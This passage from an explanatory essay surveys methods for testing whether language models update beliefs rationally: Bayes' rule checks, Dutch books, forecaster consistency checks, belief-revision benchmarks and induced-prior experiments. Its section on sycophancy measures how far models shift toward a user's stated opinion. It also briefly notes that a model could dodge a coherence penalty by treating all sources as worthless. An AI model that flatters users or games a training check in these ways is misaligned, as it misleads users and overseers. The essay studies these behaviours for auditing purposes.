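Rare, very large values are a bigger practical problem. Suppose the source is right 99% of the time. Starting from 20%, a correct updater's reciprocal falls to about 1.04 after a confirmation and rises to 397 after a denial. The average among true claims is still 5, but nearly four fifths of it comes from the 1% of cases where the source is wrong. A sample of a hundred true claims has a 37% chance of containing no such case. The average will then be 1.04, and the agent will seem to react far too little. All hundred values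 will be identical, so the usual standard error will be zero and the auditor will be completely confident in the wrong conclusion.

To estimate the average with a standard error of 0.5, an auditor needs about 144 true claims if the source is right 80% of the time and about 6,200 if it is right 99% of the time. The test therefore works best with moderately reliable evidence, where surprises are common and mild.

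Errors in reading the model's beliefs also inflate the average reciprocal. If a belief of 20% is read as 15% half the time and 25% the other half, the average is 5.33 instead of 5, and the model seems to overreact. The same five-point error around a belief of 6% would raise the average from about 17 to 55. If the model reports 0% for something that later happens, the average is infinite. The auditor could leave out such reports, but they may be the worst overreactions in the sample.

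### When Bayes' rule is not the best rule

All these tests treat a departure from Bayes' rule as a fault. But *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that an agent whose world model is wrong can sometimes learn more by updating less than the rule requires.

Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, but a Bayesian agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail divides them by three. After 300 tosses with 200 heads, the odds have grown by a factor of 3 to the power 100. The agent is practically certain of the 75% hypothesis and will keep predicting 75% forever. The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that such agents generally settle on whichever of their hypotheses is closest to the truth.

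Bervoets and colleagues study a more conservative rule, which psychologists proposed in the 1960s to describe how people update:

$$\text{new belief}=(1-\gamma)\times\text{old belief}+\gamma\times\text{Bayesian posterior}$$

The agent moves only a fraction γ of the way that Bayes' rule would take it, and the fraction shrinks as observations accumulate, for instance as one over their number. With the coin, the agent's belief in the 75% hypothesis settles at 5/6. Its prediction for the next toss is then

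$$\tfrac56\times\tfrac34+\tfrac16\times\tfrac14=\tfrac23$$

which is exactly right. The belief settles there because the pull in each direction balances. From 5/6, Bayes' rule would go to 15/16 after a head and 5/8 after a tail, and with heads two thirds of the time, these average 5/6.

Bervoets and colleagues prove that this happens generally when the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which allows every possible observation. The conservative agent's predictions converge to the mixture of its hypotheses that is closest to the truth. In one of their examples, an agent assumes that diet and sleep affect health independently, when diet also affects sleep. A mixture of the agent's hypotheses can reproduce this connection, so a conservative agent can learn it, while a Bayesian never can. Even a mild confirmation bias can help. In a version of the coin example where the agent reacts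 somewhat more to heads than to tails, its prediction settles at 73%, still closer to the truth than the Bayesian's 75%.

An agent that makes better predictions can still be worse at judging whether a claim is true. Suppose a signal appears two thirds of the time if a claim is true and one third of the time if it is false. An agent has this backwards and expects the signal 10% of the time if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. When the claim is true, a Bayesian with these beliefs becomes certain that it is false, while the conservative agent stops at a 29% belief that it is true. Now suppose the agent has the direction right but exaggerates the signal's strength, expecting it 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. When the claim is true, the Bayesian becomes certain that it is true, while the conservative agent stops at 71%.

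Slow updating doesn't always give this protection. Bervoets and colleagues show that an agent who raises the likelihood to a constant power below 1, as in the weighted version of Bayes' rule, becomes certain of the same hypothesis as a Bayesian but takes longer. Overreaction doesn't help either, since it can make beliefs swing wildly without ever settling.

The conservative rule could also explain the move from 20% to 30%. With γ = 1/3, the model moves a third of the way from 20% to the 50% the auditor expected. After a denial, this model would fall to 15%, while the underweighting and distrustful models would fall to 13%. Its beliefs still average 20% across true and false claims together, so a simple check for drift would not detect the underreaction. Bossaerts's test would, because the model's average reciprocal among true claims would be about 4 instead of 5. Whether the underreaction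 is a flaw depends on the world model. If the model is right about its source, it is wasting information, but if its hypotheses about the world are all slightly wrong, the habit could improve its predictions over a long series of observations.

A Bayesian could get the same benefit by adding the missing mixtures to its list of hypotheses, so the original fault lies in the list, and the conservative rule compensates for it. Flawed reasoning and a flawed model are also hard to separate in principle. Bervoets and colleagues note that the conservative rule always matches Bayes' rule under some other signal model, much as Bohren and Hauser found for other biased rules. Here, the agent acts as though each observation had a probability of 1 − γ of being noise drawn from its own current predictions. That signal model has to change whenever the agent's beliefs do, which makes it a strange model to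 hold, but no single update could rule it out.

Bervoets and colleagues also suggest using the rule as a warning sign. If at least one hypothesis on the list is correct, and no two make the same predictions, a conservative agent eventually becomes certain of the correct one. An agent that remains undecided between hypotheses after a very long run of data therefore has reason to suspect that all of them are wrong. They leave open how long the agent should wait and how undecided it must remain.

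## Contradictions that no world model excuses

Bossaerts's test works for any prior, but an agent with a false signal model can still fail it. An auditor can instead look for beliefs that contradict one another, which requires no assumptions about the agent's world model. If someone gives a claim a 60% chance of being true and a 60% chance of being false, no prior or view of the evidence can justify both numbers. Finance has a similar test, which needs no theory of the return investors require.

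### One company at two prices

Under the law of one price, an asset can't sell at two prices at once, because traders would buy at the lower price and sell at the higher until the gap closed. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, examined a striking exception.

On 2 March 2000 the computer networking company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Investors could therefore buy Palm directly or get it by buying 3Com, which also had a profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, so a 3Com share should have cost at least

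$$1.525\times \$95.06\approx \$145$$

It cost $81.81. At these prices, the rest of 3Com was worth −$63 a share, or about −$22 billion in total.

A missing risk factor can't explain this gap, though it might explain the high returns on small companies. A 3Com share would pay at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares in every possible future, so it should have been worth at least as much, whatever probabilities investors gave to those futures and however much they valued a dollar in each. Palm wasn't the only case. Lamont and Thaler found 18 companies that had sold part of a subsidiary between 1996 and 2000 and planned to distribute the rest to their own shareholders. In six cases, the market at some point clearly valued the parent at less than its stake in the subsidiary, and in five of these the anomaly lasted at least two months.

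To profit from the gap, traders had to sell Palm short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. So few Palm shares were in circulation that borrowing them was expensive or impossible. That explains why traders didn't correct the price, but not why anyone paid $95 for a Palm share they could have got for less by buying 3Com. Lamont and Thaler called those buyers irrational, in a broad sense that includes being badly informed.

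Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, reply that the two claims on Palm weren't identical. Owners of traded Palm shares could lend them to short sellers, who were paying about 25% a year in April and about 50% after 9 May. 3Com couldn't lend its own Palm shares. If a Palm share costs $100 and will earn its owner $28 in lending fees before the handover, a Palm share inside 3Com is worth $72. 3Com could also cancel the handover. In an earlier study of 84 similar cases, 30% ended without the prices converging.

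Some investors still had to hold Palm shares without lending them out. Cherkes and colleagues calculate that on 21 March, when Palm cost $48.38 and 3Com $64.11, holding them could be rational for someone who gave the handover a 70% chance and expected a cancellation to destroy 57% of the value held through 3Com. They admit that outsiders may not find these beliefs reasonable. With the first day's closing prices and the same 70% chance, their formula requires an impossible loss of about 150%. For holding Palm to be rational at those prices, an investor would have had to give the handover at most a 55% chance and expect to lose everything if it failed.

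So even this test assumes that the two claims are the same, though this assumption is much easier to check than a theory of risk.

### Efficiency without a pricing model

Jarrow and Larsson (2014), in *Informational Efficiency under Short Sale Constraints*, describe a general theorem behind such tests, which they had proved in earlier work. They call a market efficient if its prices could arise in some economy of investors who each trade in their own best interest, whatever those investors believe and prefer. Such an economy exists if and only if the prices meet two conditions:

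- *No free lunch with vanishing risk*: nobody can make a profit from nothing while bringing the risk of loss as close to zero as they like.
- *No dominance*: no trading strategy always does at least as well as simply holding the asset, and sometimes better.

An economist who finds a violation can reject efficiency without choosing a pricing model, because the prices would be inefficient under any pricing model. Finding no violation proves little, since nobody can check every possible strategy. To accept efficiency, the economist has to assume a process for how prices move, check it against the data, and work out whether an efficient market could produce it.

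The theorem also assumes that investors can trade freely. Jarrow and Larsson construct a market in which a single rational investor can't sell short, and show that its prices can offer a free profit to anyone who could sell short. A test that didn't account for this restriction would wrongly reject market efficiency.

Molavi asked whether any world model could account for what an analyst observes, and Jarrow and Larsson ask a similar question. Molavi found that one nearly always could, because the analyst saw only how beliefs about a single question changed. Related claims constrain one another's probabilities, just as related assets constrain one another's prices.

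### Dutch books

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the corresponding theorem for beliefs in 1937. He treated each of an agent's probabilities as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at these prices that makes a profit whatever happens. He showed that a Dutch book exists if and only if no single probability distribution fits all of the agent's probabilities.

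*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's forecasts of a share's next daily return. The model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. If the model traded $1 bets at these probabilities, a trader could buy the two separate bets from it for 78.33 cents and sell it the combined bet for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel, so the trader would keep about 3.3 cents whatever the share did. This guaranteed profit shows that the three probabilities can't come from one world model.

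This contradiction involves no new evidence, so it can't be a fault in the updating rule. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to belief changes. Take the model that moved from 20% to 30%, and suppose it had said that the source confirms 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. By its own numbers, there was a 32% chance of a confirmation, and a 16% chance that the claim was true and the source would confirm it. A bookmaker who knows that the model will move to 30% can trade at its prices:

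1. Before the report, sell the model a ticket for 16 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true and confirmed. Use the money to buy a ticket that pays 50 cents if the source confirms the claim.
2. Sell the model a ticket for 6.4 cents that pays 20 cents if the source confirms the claim.
3. If the confirmation arrives, buy a ticket from the model for 30 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true.

If there is no confirmation, the bookmaker keeps the 6.4 cents. If there is one, the two $1 tickets cancel. The bookmaker collects 50 cents and pays out 30 cents and 20 cents, which again leaves a profit of 6.4 cents. The profit disappears only if the model moves to 50%, as Bayes' rule requires.

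### Checking an update against the model's own likelihoods

The bookmaker needed only the model's stated estimate of the source's reliability, not the source's true reliability. The same is true of an auditor who, like Atwell and colleagues, compares a model's posterior with the one that its own prior and likelihoods imply. The table shows how this comparison would work for a model that gives a probability of 20% before the report and 30% after it.

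| | Stated chance of a confirmation if the claim is true, and if false | Posterior these imply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusts the source and says so | 63%, 37% | 30% | Passes |
| Distrusts the source but repeats its advertised accuracy | 80%, 20% | 50% | Fails |
| Underweights evidence | 80%, 20% | 50% | Fails |
| Low prior | 80%, 20% | 50% | Fails |

A pass is good evidence for distrust, unless the model chose its likelihoods afterwards to justify its answer. A failure still has at least three explanations. Asking for a forecast could again help separate them, but not if the models calculate the chance of confirmation from the numbers they have already stated, because every forecast would then be 32%.

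*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* runs this check on a large scale to calculate the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, taking the prior, likelihoods and posterior each from a separate conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o write test material in ten categories, each with at least five possible answers, twenty pieces of evidence and three conversation histories. For pairs of answers, they measured the probability that a model assigned to the words of each answer, with and without the evidence, and to the words of the evidence given each answer. They then compared how much the evidence changed the odds between the two answers with the change implied by the model's likelihoods. The models had up to about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text.

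The correlation between actual and implied changes was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Models moved in the implied direction 64% to 76% of the time, but they moved too little. Their slopes were between 0.30 and 0.48, while a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1.

These slopes may not show underweighting, even though they resemble the 39% weight in the 20%-to-30% example. Each likelihood here is the probability of an exact sentence, so it depends on phrasing as well as content. Random error in the implied changes flattens the slope. If irrelevant differences in wording caused half the variation in those changes, a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of about 0.5. The researchers found flatter slopes when the evidence sentences were less probable, which would fit this explanation, but they did not determine the cause.

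### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Auditors can also look for contradictions among forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, devised ten such checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to one. Another requires the probability of A, times the probability of B if A happens, to equal the probability of both. A third is the martingale property in a form that needs only the model's own answers:

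$$P(A)=P(A\mid B)\,P(B)+P(A\mid \neg B)\,P(\neg B)$$

Unlike the Martingale Score, this check doesn't replace the model's own expectation with a real-world average.

Paleka and colleagues counted an inconsistency as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110%. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the check on opposites 58% of the time and the martingale check 47% of the time. A forecaster that always gives 50% would pass both but fail the multiplication check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The multiplication check was also the best predictor of accuracy. Forecasters' violations of it had a correlation of 0.92 with their Brier scores on these questions.

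The best recent models contradict themselves much less. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on questions that depend on a hidden fact, such as whether a news source is careful, judging from its track record. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the source is careful, and would believe its story with 90% confidence if so and 50% if not. When asked directly about the story, it should say

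$$0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.5=74\%$$

Potash asked for each number in a separate chat. On average, direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of what their other answers implied. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, equivalent to about nine percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to test whether the gaps were noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's mostly changed from one wording to the next, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's tended to persist, which suggests that its beliefs really conflicted. Potash also had the correct answers, which showed where the errors arose. When DeepSeek V4-Pro contradicted itself, it made larger errors in judging the hidden fact than in working out what would follow from it.

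### When the news contradicts an old belief

Logicians have their own rules for agents that either believe something or don't. The best known come from the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Under these rules, an agent that learns something new should believe it, keep its beliefs free of contradictions, and add nothing that doesn't follow from the new information and what it already believed.

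*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether models follow these rules and several others on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. All seven models tested usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they often drew conclusions that didn't follow and dropped beliefs that the new information had no bearing on. Over a series of revisions, they also held on to information that had been withdrawn. Reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over several revisions.

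Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, says that the theory describes rational revision, so real cases that break its rules are irrational. This seems too strict a judgment on cases that break the rule that an agent must believe what it is told. A reader who distrusts a newspaper has good reason not to believe its latest story. It can also be sensible to drop a belief that new information doesn't mention. Someone who learns that an invitation gave the wrong date may start to doubt the address. These excuses don't apply to an artificial logic problem, where every statement is true by stipulation, but the benchmark assumes that the model reads the problem that way.

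### Flattery or evidence?

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is hard to test because people's opinions are often evidence. If a model raises its probability of pneumonia after a doctor describes a patient's symptoms and adds "I think it's pneumonia", the increase may be sycophancy or a reasonable response to an expert's opinion.

Atwell and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking each question in three versions. The first gave evidence about an outcome, the second added that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and the third replaced that person with "I". The questions concerned how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. The table applies each model's average shift to a starting belief of 50%.

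| | After a named person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

GPT-4o mini shifted almost as far toward a stranger's view as toward the user's, so most of its shift looks like a response to evidence. Llama did not shift toward the stranger's view but shifted far toward the user's, which looks like flattery. But this comparison assumes that the model has no reason to think users are better informed than strangers, and users who ask about their own family or workplace usually know more about it than a stranger does.

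Atwell and colleagues' second measure compares the model's answer with a posterior calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods. That posterior reflects the evidence but gives the user's opinion no weight. If a model reached the right posterior and then sensibly gave the opinion a little weight, it would appear to become less rational.

An auditor could fix this by asking for likelihoods for the opinion too. If the model estimates that users hold such an opinion 60% of the time when it is true and 40% when it is false, the opinion should multiply the model's odds by 1.5, raising its probability from 50% to 60%. A move to 76% multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which contradicts those estimates. The auditor should ask about users in a chat where nobody has expressed a view, since a sycophantic model might also exaggerate how reliable its user is.

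Giving opposite answers to two users isn't proof of sycophancy either. If a model's prior for a claim is 50% and its estimate of users' accuracy is 70%, it should assign the claim a probability of 70% when the user thinks it's true and 30% when the user thinks it's false.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers that agreed best with Bayes' rule. The extra shift for users fell by about 90%, but largely because the model began deferring to other people as well. The shift for named strangers rose from roughly zero to the equivalent of a move from 50% to 66%.

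### What these tests take for granted

A contradiction is genuine only if the model interpreted the questions as the auditor intended. Andrews and Sarkar asked about exact ranges of a share's return so that their questions would be logically related. Even so, adding a news headline to the prompt made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. If a model reads something into those details, it is answering slightly different questions each time, much as Palm shares held inside 3Com differed slightly from traded ones.

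These tests also assume that the number a model states is the belief it uses. Economists distinguish stated beliefs from *revealed* beliefs, which they infer from what people choose. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) estimated a demand curve from the probabilities behind a model's choices, and got a markedly different curve from the probabilities the model stated when asked. Models can also be poor at predicting their own answers. When Atwell and colleagues asked models how often they would call a claim true if asked ten times, the answers departed further from Bayes' rule (an average error of 0.43) than directly stated probabilities did (0.31). Smolin and Wilder's results are more reassuring about the most capable models.

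A model that can see the prior and likelihoods it has already given could also pass by calculating the matching posterior, even if it wouldn't use that posterior when giving advice. Asking for each in a separate chat prevents this, but requires the model's beliefs to be stable between chats, and Filbry and colleagues found they often aren't. If each chat is coherent by itself, the auditor may be looking at many consistent agents with different world models. A user with only one conversation might never notice, but a hospital running thousands of copies would get conflicting advice.

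A model may not have a belief until someone asks for it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a model picks a secret word for a guessing game. The experimenters asked at several points which word it had picked, and took its changing answers as evidence of a changing belief. The model may instead have had no fixed word and settled on one only when they asked. Likewise, an auditor who asks a model for its prior might be causing the model to form one.

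### Coherent and wrong

An agent can pass every coherence test and still be badly wrong about the world. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody could make a Dutch book against this forecaster, because the forecaster's probabilities are coherent.

Coherent models tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked fifteen models by coherence and by accuracy, and the two rankings correlated at 0.91. Potash found that each model tended to make larger errors where it contradicted itself more. This is partly arithmetic, because if two answers that should agree are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. But two answers can agree and both be wrong. Even where Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly contradicted itself, its direct answers were off by the equivalent of shifting a probability near 50% by about ten percentage points.

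The link could also weaken if developers penalize incoherent answers in training, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts improved on those checks, but not reliably on others or in accuracy. A model could avoid such a penalty entirely by treating every source as worthless, since its beliefs would then never contradict one another, but no report would ever change them.

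## Experiments in which the auditor sets the prior

A model that treats every source as uninformative can pass a coherence test, but it will fail a test in which the auditor knows how informative each report is. Psychologists and economists have run such tests on people since the 1960s. They build a small artificial world, tell the subject how it works, and compare the subject's answers with those Bayes' rule gives.

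### Balls from a hidden cage

In a version by Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether, the experimenter has two bingo cages, A and B, each holding a known mix of balls. A die roll determines which cage is used, for instance A on a one or a two and B otherwise. The experimenter draws six balls from that cage without saying which one it is, putting each ball back before the next draw. The subject sees the balls and says which cage they probably came from.

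The die gives the subject an *induced prior*, meaning one that the experimenter sets by telling or showing the subject how the state was drawn. Here it is a one-third chance of cage A. The contents of the cages fix the likelihoods. Suppose A holds four red balls and two blue, B holds three of each, and the sample is four red and two blue. It looks exactly like cage A, but it is only slightly more likely to come from there:

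$$\frac{(2/3)^4\,(1/3)^2}{(1/2)^6}\approx 1.40$$

The prior odds of 1 to 2 for cage A become posterior odds of 0.70 to 1, so A has a probability of 41% and B is the better answer. A subject who says A has probably judged by resemblance and ignored the die.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had instead asked people to judge from a description whether someone was an engineer or a lawyer. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) recounts Grether's objection that experimenters can't control how much information such a description conveys. They can calculate how much a draw of balls conveys.

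### Grether's regression

Grether also supplied the standard way to analyse the answers. It uses the rule with an exponent a on the prior and b on the evidence, which *Inertial Updating* (2023) describes as a simple generalisation of Bayes' rule. In logarithms, the exponents become ordinary multipliers:

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=a\,\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}+b\,\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}+\text{error}$$

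The subject reports the probability on the left, and the experimenter chooses everything on the right except a and b. A linear regression over many rounds estimates a and b, provided the experimenter varies the prior and the evidence separately.

Several pairs of weights explained the move from 20% to 30% equally well. One more round, with a prior of 50% and a source that is again right 80% of the time, separates them because the log of even odds is zero, so a has no effect.

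| Weight on prior (a) and evidence (b) | Belief after a confirmation, from 20% | Belief after a confirmation, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (Bayes' rule) | 50% | 80% |
| 1 and 0.39 | 30% | 63% |
| 1.61 and 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 67% |

The extra round also exposes the model in the last row, which would have passed the original audit.

Inducing the prior should also rule out the low-prior explanation, since a model that has just read about the die has no reason to start at 10%. But a model that half-trusts its source will move from 50% to 63%, as will one that underweights evidence, and the regression will estimate b at about 0.39 for both.

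### Weak signals and strong signals

The regression assumes that b is the same for all evidence, but in people it varies. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had more diamonds than spades. Participants used the suit of the card to estimate the probability that it came from each deck. The experimenters varied the strength of the evidence by changing the mix of suits.

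Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but people updated too little when the card was strong evidence and too much when it was weak. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that people underreact, because they had tested only strong evidence. A 2019 survey by Benjamin covers more than 500 experimental conditions of this kind, and a single signal was right at least 60% of the time in all of them.

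In a 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers. If S is the log of the true likelihood ratio, people on average behaved as though it were

$$\hat S=0.88\times S^{0.76}$$

For a signal that is equally accurate whichever deck is in use, the curve implies the following.

| True accuracy of the signal | 51% | 55% | 64% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy that people act on | 52% | 56% | 64% | 76% | 88% |

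Grether's b is about 1.9 for the weakest of these signals and 0.7 for the strongest. An auditor who tests a model only with excellent sources could therefore conclude that it underreacts to evidence, and miss that it overreacts to weak evidence such as rumours.

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that this happens because people know which way a card points but have only a rough sense of how strongly, so they shade their estimate towards a middling strength, which is a sensible way to handle a rough estimate. On this account, the updating rule isn't at fault. The pattern was stronger in people whose answers varied more and in those who scored lower on a test of careful thinking, as one would expect if rough estimates were the cause. So even when the experimenter states every number, a subject can apply Bayes' rule to a slightly wrong model of the signal.

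### Language models at the cages

Mu et al. gave the cage experiments to several OpenAI models and compared the models' results with those of the original human subjects. They scored each subject's *efficiency*, which is its expected chance of naming the right cage divided by a perfect Bayesian's. Mistakes in easy cases lower efficiency more than mistakes in close ones, where either answer is nearly as good.

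People scored above 96%. In an experiment first run on students in Wisconsin, GPT-3.5 scored 12.1% lower than people. It scored 21.9% lower in a harder version by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, which asks for a probability instead of a choice. GPT-4 roughly matched people. GPT-4o beat them by 1% in the first version and 3.5% in the harder one, and o1, which Mu and colleagues tested less thoroughly, was nearly perfect. The models' written answers suggest why they made errors. GPT-3.5 often ignored the die, while GPT-4 usually identified Bayes' rule as the right method but made algebra mistakes.

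A subject can choose the more probable cage every time and still underweight both the prior and the evidence. If it gives both half their proper weight, it halves the log-odds, which never changes which cage is more probable. Holt and Smith's version of the experiment would reveal this error.

The cage problem is also a textbook exercise that supplies all the numbers at once. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) instead presents the evidence over many turns of a conversation. It tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best models of 2026.

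The simplest task was a coin that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The models saw 100 tosses, one per turn, and had to predict the next. If every possible bias was equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

$$\frac{\text{heads so far}+1}{\text{tosses so far}+2}$$

so 15 heads in 20 tosses should give 73%. The models usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%.

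Whether the small models are conservative and the large ones rash depends on one's assumptions. Someone who expects most coins to be nearly fair should stay near 50% for longer. But such a prior is a less plausible explanation for a model that still gives 60% after 75 heads in 100 tosses, because the prior would have to be worth about 150 tosses. The prompt told the large models to "Predict the next flip", and the researchers took the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's belief. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is heads every time, so a model could put nearly all its probability on that answer while having an accurate view of the coin.

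In the second task, the models read about four types of film viewer, saw 50 ratings by one viewer with the film titles disguised, and had to work out the viewer's type and predict another rating. Samanta and colleagues measured how far each answer was from the Bayesian one on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). The largest Llama model was closer to the Bayesian answer than the smallest on the viewer's type (45 compared with 61), but further from it on the predicted rating (53 compared with 28).

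The Bayesian reference used the full range of ratings that each type gave each film, while the models saw only the average. An average of three stars can mean that everyone gives three, or that half give one and half give five. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that some gap between the models and the reference is therefore to be expected.

When all the tosses came in a single prompt, the smaller models could give visibly different answers from the ones they gave turn by turn. This side result may be the clearest sign of bad reasoning in these experiments, because it's hard to think of a sensible view of coins that would justify the difference.

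### Believing the instructions

All these experiments rely on the assumption that the subject believes what the experimenter says. Shmaya and Yariv showed that, without this assumption, almost any behaviour is consistent with Bayes' rule.

Noor and Yang study a Bayesian who only partly believes the instructions. Their agent gives the stated set-up a probability τ, its *trust*, and otherwise expects the signals to come from some rival process of its own imagining. With P for the stated probabilities and R for the rival's, the agent uses the likelihood ratio

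$$\frac{\tau\,P(E\mid H)+(1-\tau)\,R(E\mid H)}{\tau\,P(E\mid\neg H)+(1-\tau)\,R(E\mid\neg H)}$$

The model that distrusts its source has this form, with a trust of 44% and a coin flip as the rival.

Noor and Yang found a way to detect such an agent. If an agent trusts the set-up completely, only the ratio of the two stated likelihoods matters, so evidence with probabilities of 80% and 20% should move it exactly as far as evidence with probabilities of 8% and 2%. An agent with doubts will react differently to the second, because the signal is rare under the stated set-up, while the rival process might produce it all the time. In one of their examples, someone gets a text from a sibling asking for money. The message is probably genuine if the sibling texts every day, but it may well be a scam if the sibling never texts, even if the stated odds that the sibling is in need are the same in both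 cases.

### The 20%-to-30% example with a rarer signal

Suppose the auditor tells the model about a device whose green light comes on with a probability of 8% if the claim is true and 2% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is still 4, so a Bayesian who trusts this description should go from 20% to 50% when the light comes on.

The underweighting model raises 4 to the power 0.39, as before, and goes to 30%. The distrustful model thinks that the light may simply be coming on at random half the time. Its likelihood ratio is now

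$$\frac{0.44\times 0.08+0.56\times 0.5}{0.44\times 0.02+0.56\times 0.5}=\frac{0.315}{0.289}\approx 1.09$$

which takes it from 20% to only 21%.

This happens because the signal is also evidence about whether the instructions are true. After the ordinary report, the model's trust in them falls from 44% to 33%, because a coin flip would have produced a confirmation more often than the stated source. After the rare signal, its trust falls to 5%. In both cases its belief is a weighted average of 50%, the right answer if the instructions are true, and 20%, the right answer if the signal is a coin flip. The weight on 50% is the model's remaining trust in the instructions.

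| Stated probability of the signal if the claim is true, and if false | 80%, 20% | 40%, 10% | 8%, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweights evidence | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Low prior | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Distrusts the source | 30% | 26% | 21% |

Grether's regression couldn't make this separation. It also works for more than one kind of faulty rule, because Noor and Yang checked several well-known alternatives to Bayes' rule, including Grether's, and found that only the ratio matters in all of them. They also prove that an agent that violates this property but keeps the other basic properties of Bayesian updating must be a Bayesian with partial trust. If the auditor can observe the agent's choices under enough different set-ups, at least one of which leaves its beliefs unchanged, only one level of trust and one rival process will fit. The auditor could then calculate the 44% instead of guessing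 it.

Distrust needn't always weaken the response. Noor and Yang note that a text from a sibling who never texts could also suggest an emergency. A change in the agent's answer in either direction therefore reveals distrust.

Partial trust in a source can also look like confirmation bias. Suppose the 80% source is as accurate as advertised, and the distrustful model hears from it about many claims on which the model's starting beliefs are calibrated. For claims that the model starts at 80%, its belief will rise to about 82% on average, and for claims that it starts at 20%, its belief will fall to about 18%. This happens because reports that contradict a strong belief are surprising, so they lower the model's trust in the source more than reports that agree raise it. The Martingale Score would be about 0.06, typical of the scores that He and colleagues interpret as entrenchment, although their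 models were reasoning without new evidence.

### Where the rarity test can fail

The test relies on the rival process staying the same when the auditor changes the stated numbers. Suppose the auditor makes the signal rare by saying that the source publishes only one finding in ten. A model might accept that and still doubt the source's accuracy. The rival process is then a source that also publishes one finding in ten but chooses what to report by flipping a coin, so a confirmation has a probability of 5% whether or not the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio goes back to 1.71 and the model's answer is 30%, as if it merely underweighted evidence. The test works better if the model doubts the whole story, for instance because it suspects that the prompt's writer made up the signal. Noor and Yang require the rival process and the level of trust to stay the same across set-ups, and they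 say that the analyst has to choose set-ups that meet this requirement.

A distrustful agent will also escape if it handles its distrust badly. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) told people that one of two processes had produced a signal and gave them the correct conclusion under each. Participants only had to weight the two conclusions by how well each process explained the signal. Only 8% of the answers did this correctly. A third used only the process that fitted best, and another 18% kept the original weights, as though the signal gave no evidence about which process had produced it.

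A model with the second habit and 44% trust would average 50% and 20% with fixed weights and answer 33%, however rare the signal was. The auditor would see no change and conclude that the model believed the instructions. A model with the first habit and the same trust would adopt the coin-flip theory outright and answer 20% in all three columns of the table.

An agent that fully trusts the instructions can still fail the test if it misjudges small probabilities. If it reads 8% as 10% and 2% as 4%, it will use a ratio of 2.5 and reach only 38%. This error is mathematically indistinguishable from distrust, because a partly trusting agent with a random rival also behaves as if it had added the same amount to both probabilities. Asking the model to state the two likelihoods before it answers would help tell the two apart.

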